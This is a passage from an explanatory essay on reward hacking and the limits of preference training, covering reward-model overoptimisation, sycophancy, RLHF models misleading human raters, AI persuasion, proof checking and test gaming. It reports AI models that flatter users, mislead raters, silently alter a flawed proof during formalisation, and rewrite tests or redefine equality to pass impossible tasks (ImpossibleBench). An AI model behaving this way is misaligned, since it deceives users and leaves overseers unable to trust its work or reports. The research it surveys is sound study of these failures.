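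Independence is the weak point, and Kwa and colleagues show that a slightly weaker condition is not enough. In their counterexample, the proxy is correct on average at every level of quality, and its errors are light-tailed. It errs only on answers of middling quality and scores very good and very bad answers exactly. Extremely good answers are so rare that the highest scores go mostly to middling answers that the proxy overrates. As the required score rises, the expected quality of the answers that reach it falls back to the average.

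To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Neither showed clear signs of heavy tails, although one test was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that the larger reward model would score highly. A language model that used the best sequence they found in 1% of its answers would drift by 13 nats, more than best-of-60,000 sampling does, and gain less than 0.03 in average score. A better search might find sequences that the reward model overrates by more.

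Light tails seem to conflict with the fall that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues prefer the explanation that real errors are not independent of quality, so answers with high errors also tend to be worse. They add that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails. Either way, they conclude that the drift penalty alone can't explain why preference training has worked as well as it has. Limiting scores to a fixed range rules out heavy tails, but it can create a new error. For example, a trading program with capped rewards would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a huge one.

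### A legal model that stopped answering

The effect can be severe when the proxy contains no measure of correctness. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model, on yes-or-no legal questions from LegalBench. The reward depended on the number of citations, legal jargon terms and words in an answer, not on whether it was right. The model wrote eight answers to each question, and training made those that scored above the group's average more likely. The objective included a drift penalty.

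Over about 15,000 scored answers, the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7. Sahoo and Shenk also tracked a true reward, which was 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. It stayed near zero throughout, although the model's accuracy fell sharply. Before training, the model gave a properly formatted answer to 90% of 320 test questions and was right on 50%, so right and wrong answers nearly cancelled out. After training, it gave a formatted answer to only 11% and was right on 7%.

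The model may not have lost much legal ability. After training, it was right on 66% of the questions it answered, up from 56% before, but the 66% comes from only about 35 answers. On a smaller test set, its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 54% to 20%, but it answered only five questions after training.

Sahoo and Shenk argue that declining to answer is the best response to such a reward. Their proof shows something weaker, because a long answer that ends in "yes" or "no" would score as well as an equally long one that doesn't. In the experiment, a limit of 256 tokens favoured responses without a verdict. The model was told to put its verdict last, and its responses averaged 250 tokens in the second half of training, so the limit may have cut off many verdicts. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't yet distinguish this truncation from a learned tendency to avoid giving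 a verdict, and that they tested only one model with one random seed.

This is an extreme case, since real reward models usually contain some information about correctness. But the experiment also shows how a warning sign can fail. Sahoo and Shenk designed a "Confidence Theater Score" to detect answers that only look lawyerly. The score depended almost entirely on length, which the proxy also rewarded, so it rose to near its maximum and stopped distinguishing good answers from bad. A check on whether case names looked plausible did no better, passing all 12 names it found after training.

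### Raising the peak

Sahoo and Shenk propose several remedies but haven't tested them. The first is to add correctness to the reward. A small bonus would make a correct verdict worth adding to a long answer. But a bare "Answer: Yes" scores about −1.1 on the old reward, while the trained model's long answers average about 1.0, so the bonus would have to exceed about 2 points for the bare answer to compete. They also suggest penalising missing verdicts, asking for the verdict first, and counting only citations that appear in a database of real cases.

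Developers can also stop before the peak if they have a measure that the optimisation hasn't used. AIRA₂, one of the automated research systems that Akhbari describes, divides the data for each task into three parts. Its agents train models on one part and select among them by their scores on another. The system hides the third part until the run ends, so the final score shows how much of the apparent progress came from selection.

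Gans recommends keeping preferences out of training where possible and applying them afterwards, for example by choosing among several answers to a user's request. If the preferences change, developers can replace the scoring rule without retraining the model. But choosing afterwards doesn't protect against a bad score, as the three answers in best-of-n sampling showed. It also takes more computing power for every request, and Gans accepts that training is the better option when generating many candidates isn't practical.

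The remedy that most directly raises the ceiling is to collect new ratings on the optimised model's own answers and train a new reward model on them. C is rare at first, so the original raters may never have seen it, but it becomes common once the model starts to exploit it. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their reinforcement-learning curve. If developers split the same total drift d into k equal rounds, each with a fresh reward model, the final gold score rises by

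$$b\,d\,\log k$$

Going from one round to two would therefore help as much as going from two to four. Gao and colleagues didn't run this experiment. The estimate assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the drifts add up, and it must fail when the rounds become very short. It also assumes that the gold model's choices are correct. With real people, new ratings fix the proxy only if the raters can tell that C is worse than A.

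## Can a model learn to do better than its raters can judge?

Silver and Sutton think that relying on human prejudgement usually limits how well a model can perform. How low that limit is depends on which mistakes raters make and whether different raters make the same ones.

### What a rater's choice teaches

Suppose many raters compare two explanations of the bridge fault, a correct one that identifies the missing brace and a friendly one that blames the handrail. If a share p of the raters choose the correct one, a reward model that fits the Bradley–Terry formula exactly gives it a lead of

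$$r_{\text{correct}}-r_{\text{friendly}}=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If the language model wrote both explanations equally often before training, the ideal model under the preference-training objective then favours the correct one by odds of

$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

to one, where β is again the strength of the drift penalty. With β = 0.2, this gives:

| Raters who choose the correct explanation | Its lead in reward | How often the trained model writes it |
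|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.20 | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 88% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 73% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 40% | −0.41 | 12% |

When raters split evenly, their choices give the model nothing to learn from, so it doesn't change. When most prefer the handrail, training moves the model towards the mistake. But in the 60% row, each rater is wrong four times in ten and the trained model only about once in eight. Training amplifies the majority's preference, so a model can be more reliable than any of its raters, just as three engineers with independent errors were more reliable together than alone. Real raters often disagree. Casper and colleagues cite three major RLHF projects in which raters agreed with one another, or with the researchers, 63% to 77% of the time.

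Now suppose that 60% of raters are right on 80% of the questions and only 40% are right on the rest. A single rater is then right 56% of the time, and the trained model 73%. Weakening the penalty raises the model's accuracy towards 80%, the share of questions on which most raters prefer the better answer. If nothing the model learns on one question helps it with another, its accuracy can't exceed that share.

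Comparisons also don't record how much better one answer is than another. In an example from Casper and colleagues, one kind of answer always has a value of 1. The other has a value of 10, but raters recognise this only 40% of the time and otherwise think it is worthless. They therefore choose the first kind 60% of the time, and training favours it, even though their own estimates of the second kind's value are higher on average.

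### Confidence hides mistakes

Errors of this kind matter most when raters share them. To look for shared errors, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, 2023) had one group of crowdworkers score the overall quality of 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from 1 to 5. Another group checked the same texts for ten types of error. Refusals to answer lowered the overall score most. Factual errors lowered it much less, perhaps because checking a fact takes more effort than noticing a refusal.

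The crowdworkers who were looking for errors also missed some. Hosking and colleagues had models write 1,500 more texts, some with hidden instructions to sound authoritative and some with hidden instructions to sound unsure, and carefully checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error. The crowdworkers found too few factual errors overall, and missed more of them in assertive texts. The researchers found fewer factual errors in hesitant texts than in ordinary ones, but the crowdworkers found more.

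Assertiveness and overall quality scores had a correlation of 0.68. Better answers may deserve more confidence, so this alone doesn't show that raters reward a confident tone. Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same quality score. They call this preliminary evidence, because the two models differ in other ways.

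### Agreeing with the user

Raters also tend to like answers that agree with them. Researchers call a model sycophantic when it seeks approval in unwanted ways, for example by endorsing a user's mistake. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. After an assistant answered a question, the researchers replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. In another test, an assistant's accuracy fell by up to 27% when the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer.

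To find out whether raters had encouraged this, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's training data. GPT-4 compared each pair of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected the rater's choice. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, though raters also favoured truthful answers. No feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, but training can amplify a small preference. With β = 0.2 as before, if raters preferred the more agreeable of two answers 56% of the time, the ideal model would write it 77% of the time.

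Sharma and colleagues then collected 266 common misconceptions and compared answers that agreed with the misconception to answers that corrected it. The reward model Anthropic used for Claude 2 preferred a persuasive, sycophantic answer to a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction with an explanation, but on the hardest misconceptions it still chose the sycophantic answer 45% of the time. Crowdworkers who couldn't look anything up were also less reliable on harder misconceptions.

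For each of the hardest misconceptions, Sharma and colleagues told a model to be sycophantic and had it write 4,096 answers. The answer that the reward model ranked first was sycophantic about 75% of the time. A perfect judge of truth would have reduced that to about 25%, so on roughly half of these misconceptions the model had written a truthful answer that the reward model didn't rank first. The same reward model chose truthful answers more often when the researchers put a request for truthfulness at the start of the conversation it was scoring, so it evidently had some information about truth that its ordinary scores didn't use.

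Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Some forms increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, while choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 ordinary answers reduced others. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, so raters' preferences can't be its only cause.

Developers have since replaced the models in these 2023 studies, but the behaviour has lasted. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models from five families, taken at different stages of training. Models with only pretraining rarely dropped an answer when a user objected, but every version with later training sometimes did. When the objection named an alternative, most later versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. Later training includes imitation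 of example answers as well as preference training, so these results don't show that the raters caused the behaviour. The study also didn't include the leading closed models.

Sycophancy is also hard to measure, because a person who objects is sometimes right, and the assistant should then change its answer. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identifies five ways of measuring it in the literature. They object that none of this research examines how people perceive the answers, although sycophancy is about an effect on people.

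### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began to reverse it on 28 April because the model had become sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

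OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company explained, in a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, that its changes had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". This suggests that the main signal had separated useful answers from flattering ones better than users' clicks did.

The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* describes why the company didn't notice the problem in time. Its usual evaluations and small user trials didn't reveal the problem, and it had no specific test for sycophancy. Some expert testers had raised concerns about the model's manner, but OpenAI relied on the positive test results. Two years earlier, Casper and colleagues had pointed out that if developers use human approval both to train a model and to evaluate it, the evaluation will tend to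 miss whatever the training got wrong.

### Rankings by user vote

Chatbot Arena, the best-known public ranking of language models, also depends on users' approval. As *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes it, a user writes a request, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the more helpful one. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula. The ranking covers a wide range of uses because voters choose their own requests, but it has all the weaknesses of quick human judgement.

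The site's rules have also created a weakness. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that the site let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most. In a simulation, choosing the best of ten versions raised the top score by about 100 points. On the usual scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes. The researchers also entered models on the real site and found that a company could gain an advantage even by submitting identical copies of the same model.

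When the copies are identical, the gain comes entirely from luck in the voting, which is the regressional form of Goodhart's law. This luck inflates a model's rank without making the model worse. But some developers train on the votes, which can change the models themselves.

### Do models learn to mislead their raters?

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes in one experiment. The language model had to choose between two answers to a question about a story and argue for its choice. The stories came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension collection, and averaged about 5,000 tokens. A second version used a reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments. A third used programming problems and rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests, because raters in a pilot study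 had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes per answer, and ten students to judge the programs, with ten minutes per program. The last two columns show how often the judges accepted wrong work as correct.

| Experiment | Change in approval after training (percentage points) | Wrong work accepted, before | Wrong work accepted, after |
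|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from Arena votes | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, reward from judgements of arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy hardly changed. In the second experiment, raters misjudged 58.5% of the trained model's answers, more than they would have by guessing at random. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test that a rater wrote. Raters spent at least as much time on the trained models' work, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

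Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code, and argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that errors in the set-up may explain much of the effect. The code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens during training. GPT-4o estimated that 86% to 88% of the shortened examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models weren't given the stories, so they couldn't check whether an answer was right. When the language model lacked the information to answer correctly, it could therefore improve its score only by sounding more plausible.

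Chandna and colleagues repeated the version based on Arena votes with a newer model, Llama 3.1. They gave both the language model and the reward model the whole story, and let the language model reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49%, about chance, to 72%. When they kept Llama 3.1 but shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model, the language model did little better than guessing, though its accuracy didn't fall as its reward rose. They didn't repeat the human study or the other two experiments, but they found that the program had also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

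Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique. They said shortened inputs are common in popular training software, and that they had deliberately withheld the stories from the reward model because real raters rarely have time to check a long source. They hadn't explained this in their paper, which presented the set-up as standard practice.

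The two sets of results fit the arithmetic of rater choices. If the reward contains no information about which answer is correct, training improves only the presentation. With the full story, even a general reward model built on ordinary users' votes gave enough information to raise accuracy by 23 points. Wen and colleagues therefore show what happens when human or model raters can't check the work, but they don't show that preference training usually has this effect. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in products trained on users' feedback.

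### Persuasion beyond expert level

That incentive matters more if models are very good at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI systems with people in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again. The AI systems moved opinion 8.2 points further than randomly chosen people, 5.6 points further than the best performers from a persuasion tournament, and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who included four world champions.

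In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned after studying the AI system's methods and still fell 4.1 points short. The difference disappeared when the researchers limited the AI system to the debaters' speed and length. Before that, it wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words in about 95 seconds. In the last experiment, AI systems were more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money to a charity.

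A rater is in much the same position as these participants. If a model can make a weak case more convincing than an expert could, approval becomes poorer evidence that the model is right. However, the researchers instructed these systems to persuade, and the topics were policy opinions with no answer key. The study didn't test whether persuasive answers make ratings less accurate. Its result on length suggests limiting how much a model can write before a rater has to decide.

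Persuasive skill can also help a rater who hears both sides. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had two models argue for opposite answers to questions about stories from the QuALITY dataset, in front of judges who hadn't read the stories. Human judges picked the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. Judges were more accurate when the models were more persuasive, because the true answer was easier to defend. Raters don't get this help from a single model that argues for whatever answer it has chosen.

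### Easier to judge than to produce

People can often recognise good work that they couldn't produce. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips using about 900 comparisons between short clips. Specifying a backflip in code is hard, but anyone can see which of two clips looks more like one. The robot could therefore learn the movement even though the raters couldn't program it.

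The same method fails when raters can't see what matters. Casper and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The raters watched an image without depth, and the hand learned to move between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp the object. A second camera angle would probably have corrected the raters' judgments.

Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 study by William Saunders and others at OpenAI, in which people checking a model's summaries missed over half of the critical errors even with unlimited time. Saunders and his colleagues also trained models to critique the summaries, and people who read these critiques found about 50% more flaws. In 2024 Nat McAleese and others at OpenAI trained a similar critic for computer code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with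 the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone, with fewer false reports.

A critic can help a model learn beyond what raters could judge alone if it shows them real errors they would have missed. But raters still have to decide whether the critic is right, and developers may train the critic itself on what raters find convincing. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that researchers had tested few of these aids on subtle, misleading errors, which are the ones raters most need help with.

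### Learning from weaker supervisors

The ceiling in the earlier arithmetic assumed that a model learns nothing on one question that helps it with another. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested what happens without that assumption in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained a small model on a task and used its imperfect answers as the training labels for a much larger one. The small model stood in for human raters, and the large model for a future system more able than they are. They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the large model recovered:

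$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong ceiling}-\text{weak supervisor}}$$

The student is the large model trained on the weak supervisor's labels, and the strong ceiling is the same model trained on correct labels. If the weak supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the strong ceiling 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that could only copy its supervisor would also be right 60% of the time, so it would recover none of the gap.

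GPT-4 typically recovered around half the gap on a range of language tasks when its supervisor was at about the level of GPT-2. It recovered nearly 80% when an extra term in the training objective rewarded it for keeping its confident answers when they differed from the labels. Burns and colleagues explain that a strong model has already learned much of what it needs in pretraining, so the labels mainly have to show which task to do. Random mistakes in the labels are also hard to learn because they follow no rule.

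The method worked much less well for reward modelling, where the student had to predict which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer. It usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and rarely more than 20%. This task is the most relevant to preference training, so Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably not extend well to superhuman models without further work. They also warned that a strong model might copy human errors more easily than a small model's errors, because its pretraining text contains many examples of human mistakes.

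A later method does without raters' labels. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), Jiaxin Wen and others searched for a consistent set of labels, in which a model could predict each label from the others. In tests of mathematics and common misconceptions, training on these labels worked as well as training on correct ones. It also worked better than training on crowdworkers' labels, and a reward model trained with the method outperformed one trained on human labels. The method failed when the labels were meant to reflect an arbitrary preference, such as one for poems that mention the sun. It can therefore bring out knowledge that a model already has, including knowledge its raters lack, but people still have to specify what they want.

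### Which faults can developers fix?

Casper and colleagues divide the faults of RLHF into tractable ones, which better practice could address, and fundamental ones, which would require some other method. They describe the boundary as soft. The tractable faults include careless mistakes, unrepresentative raters and raters who can't see the relevant information. The missing stories in Wen and colleagues' experiment are a tractable fault, and so is the GPT-4o update, since OpenAI could return to a better mix of rewards. The fundamental faults include the difficulty of judging hard tasks, even with full information and plenty of time, and models' ability to mislead people. Crowdworkers' trust in assertive answers is partly a fundamental fault, although Hosking and colleagues think trained, well-paid raters would reduce it.

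"Fundamental" describes a limit of RLHF, not of language models. A developer who adds debate, a critic or a checkable reward can train a model beyond what unaided raters would allow. The fundamental faults also apply most clearly to work that is better than people can do. Raters would hold a model below human level only if they judged a task less well than a competent person performs it, and in that case developers could hire the competent person. The answer key for QuALITY, for example, came from people with no time limit, while the raters who accepted 70% of the wrong answers had three minutes each.

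But expert time is expensive, and Casper and colleagues also class the trade-off between the cost and quality of feedback as fundamental. The trade-off is most severe for long tasks. An engineer can check an explanation of one missing brace in a few minutes, but checking a complete bridge design may take weeks, and some faults may not appear until years after the bridge opens.

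## Do rewards checked by tests or by the world remove the ceiling?

A program can often check an answer in a fraction of a second, and the result doesn't depend on anyone recognising good work. On tasks that can be checked this way, rewarding correct answers removes the ceiling that human raters impose, though it may introduce others.

### Learning from the attempts that pass

Training on checkable rewards makes a model's successful attempts more likely. DeepSeek's version, which many developers have copied, scores several attempts at each problem as 1 or 0 and compares each one with the rest of its group:

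$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}$$

Here r_i is the reward for attempt i, and A_i is its advantage, which sets how strongly training pushes the model towards or away from that attempt. If two of eight attempts at the beam problem reach 150 kilonewton-metres, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Nobody has to show the model how to do the calculation. Training reinforces whatever the two correct attempts did, including steps that didn't help.

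If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem once in 50 attempts will fail all eight 85% of the time. A fixed set of problems therefore stops being useful once the model always solves the easier ones and almost never solves the rest, so developers need a supply of problems that the model can solve sometimes.

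AlphaProof, from Google DeepMind, produced much of that supply itself. It writes proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. According to Silver and Sutton, it began with about 100,000 formal proofs that people had written over many years, then generated a hundred million more by working with the proof checker. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. Together with a second system for geometry, it scored 28 of 42 points, enough for a silver medal. People had translated the problems into Lean, and it took up to three days, whereas contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours. During the contest, AlphaProof also trained on its own variations of each problem, which gave it easier versions to learn from.

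In January 2025 DeepSeek reported applying the idea to ordinary written mathematics. It took a pretrained model and trained it on problems with checkable answers, without first showing it example solutions. On the 2024 AIME, an American contest for strong school students, the model's first-attempt success rate rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its solutions grew longer and it began to recheck its steps, though the reward covered only the final answer and the format. DeepSeek had avoided reward models because it found that models learn to exploit them during large-scale training. But the solutions from this model, R1-Zero, mixed languages and were hard to read, since the reward didn't measure clarity. For R1, the version meant for users, DeepSeek added example solutions and some preference training.

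### Problems that nobody had solved

Contest problems have known solutions, so a model that does well on them hasn't necessarily gone beyond what people can do. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) is a benchmark of problems that were still open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues the questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, chose 68 of 652 unsolved ones for their interest and difficulty. He included a problem only if a person who solved it could have published the solution in a high-level journal. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean.

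Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the first results, from 1 September. Five models each had one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the other four solved none. In further attempts with larger budgets, Astra raised its total to five. All the attempts cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per problem solved. The benchmark may understate what models can do, because it requires them to formalise their proofs as well as find them. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, its written proof was 18 pages long and the later Lean version was 1.2 million lines.

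By 29 October, mathematicians and AI systems had together solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to the benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of those solutions came from a single release on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. The average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

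*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) broke down the claims four days later. OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of the 372 groups and solutions of special cases for another 27%. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, so if each group corresponds to one problem, the model fully solved about 6% of them. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

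The unformalised results are less certain. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after a day because of a sign error and revised another 14. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems the model had failed to solve.

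Larger claims followed on 23 November, when OpenAI and Anthropic separately published proofs of a 1979 conjecture that arithmetic can't efficiently compute certain easily defined expressions. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that Anthropic's proof passed three independently written checkers, but that no full review by mathematicians was on public record. The same month, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced he had used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of Financial Times reporting, says researchers have verified the proof, but this second-hand report needs confirmation.

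Even counting only Epoch AI's own runs, a model has solved problems that mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. This is inconsistent with a ceiling at the level of competent people, at least for work that a program can check. The results are weaker evidence about the effect of checkable rewards in particular, because these models also learned from an enormous amount of mathematical text.

### New ability or better odds?

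To isolate what checkable rewards contribute, researchers have compared smaller models before and after training on them. The comparison uses pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Imagine a pretrained model that solves an easy beam problem in half its attempts and a hard one in 2% of them. Training raises its success on the easy problem to 95%, but it stops using the unusual method that occasionally solved the hard one, so its success there falls to zero. Averaged over the two problems, pass@k is:

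| Attempts (k) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 48% |
| 4 | 51% | 50% |
| 10 | 59% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

Training has nearly doubled the chance that the first answer a user gets is right, but it has also reduced the range of problems the model can solve at all.

Yang Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). Models trained on checkable rewards did better with one attempt, but the pretrained models they started from usually overtook them when both had dozens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a pretrained model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. On the 30 AIME problems of 2024, one trained model missed four that its pretrained version solved and solved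 none that the pretrained version missed. Yue and colleagues concluded that this training, as developers then practised it, mostly helped models find solutions they could already produce. They found that training a model to imitate a stronger model's solutions did extend the range of problems it could solve.

The most obvious objection is that a model given many attempts can guess the right answer. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that picked one at random 1,024 times would hit the right answer at least once on about 64% of the problems. Yue and colleagues anticipated this, read some of the solutions by hand, and found sound reasoning for most of the hard problems they examined. Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) used a stricter test, counting an attempt only if the answer was correct and another language model judged the reasoning correct too. On AIME problems,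 the trained model then kept its advantage even with many attempts. That result depends on how well the judging model can distinguish sound reasoning from a lucky guess.

Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia thought the earlier training runs had been too short and too narrow. In *ProRL* (2025), they trained a small model for over 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, including mathematics, code, science questions and logic puzzles. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the starting model had failed in every attempt. The gains were largest where the starting model had been weakest. On some mathematics tests where the starting model was already strong, training barely improved the results with many attempts or made them worse, much as Yue and colleagues would have predicted.

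Lifan Yuan and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test. They invented functions for transforming strings of letters, so that no pretraining text could contain them. They taught a model these functions, then rewarded it for correct answers to problems that applied two in a row. The model gained a new ability to combine functions it already knew, and could also handle longer chains than it had practised. Training it to imitate correct solutions to the same problems gave much poorer results.

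The distinction between reliability and ability also becomes less useful as tasks get longer. A model that gets each step right half the time completes a 40-step argument about once in a trillion attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds about once in eight. The original model could in principle complete the argument too, but nobody can run a trillion attempts, so in practice the improved odds amount to a new ability.

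Some of the recent mathematics seems to fit this description. Scientific American reports that experts found one of Astra's results less novel than it first appeared, because its key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Nobody had put those ideas together before. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary".

### What a proof checker certifies

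Lean is about as reliable as a checker can be, but it is still a proxy for good mathematics. It confirms that a formal proof establishes a formal statement, but someone has to make sure that the statement is the one they meant. Epoch AI fixes each statement in its benchmark in advance and accepts a submission only if it proves exactly that statement from permitted assumptions. Bloom reviewed the statements that an AI system had formalised.

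A valid Lean proof also doesn't show that the written proof beside it is valid. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrated this with school algebra in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave Astra a "proof" of a true claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative at x = 0. The correct factors are (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked Astra to turn this argument into Lean, it used the correct factors without saying so and returned a proof that passed.

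Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. In one place the paper states a bound that needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the corresponding Lean theorem needs five and so proves something weaker. The researchers claim only that the Lean code doesn't show the paper is correct, not that the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code contains a correct solution, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have found two different proofs.

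The mismatch matters for training because a reward from Lean depends only on the formal proof, so it gives a model no reason to write an explanation that people can follow. In November a committee of five physicists accepted an OpenAI proof that Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. They had checked that the Lean statement matched the problem, but they wrote that they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. According to 72news.ru, the number theorist Dongryul Kim was glad that one of the October results had solved a problem but didn't know whether anyone understood the solution.

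Lean also doesn't measure whether a theorem is worth proving. It would accept a correct proof of 2 + 2 = 4 just as it would accept one of the Riemann hypothesis. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked through 30 of OpenAI's manuscripts in his field and thought only seven were relevant, according to Infobae. Only one of the 30 had a Lean proof. Someone still has to choose the problems, as Bloom did for the Erdős benchmark, and any reward for choosing well would again depend on raters.

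### Passing the tests without doing the job

Software tests are weaker checks than Lean because they run a program on a few inputs instead of proving that it works on all of them. If a verifier tests a beam calculator on three beams, a program that stores those three answers will pass. You Wang, Michael Pradel and Zhongxin Liu (2025) examined AI-written fixes for real bugs in open-source projects and found that 7.8% counted as correct on a leading benchmark but failed the projects' full test suites.

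Test suites also leave out much of what programmers want from code. In August 2025 METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 programming tasks from large open-source projects. The model's code passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of them, but METR judged none of that code ready to merge, because it lacked things like documentation and adequate tests of its own.

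Models can also deliberately pass tests without doing the task. To measure how often they do, Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini built *ImpossibleBench* (2025). They altered the tests for existing programming tasks to contradict the written descriptions. No program could satisfy both, so every pass meant the model had gamed the tests. On tasks based on real software projects, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time when they changed a single expected value, and 54% of the time when they added a test that contradicted another one. Some models rewrote the tests, and some redefined equality so that every comparison returned true. More capable models generally gamed the tests more often.

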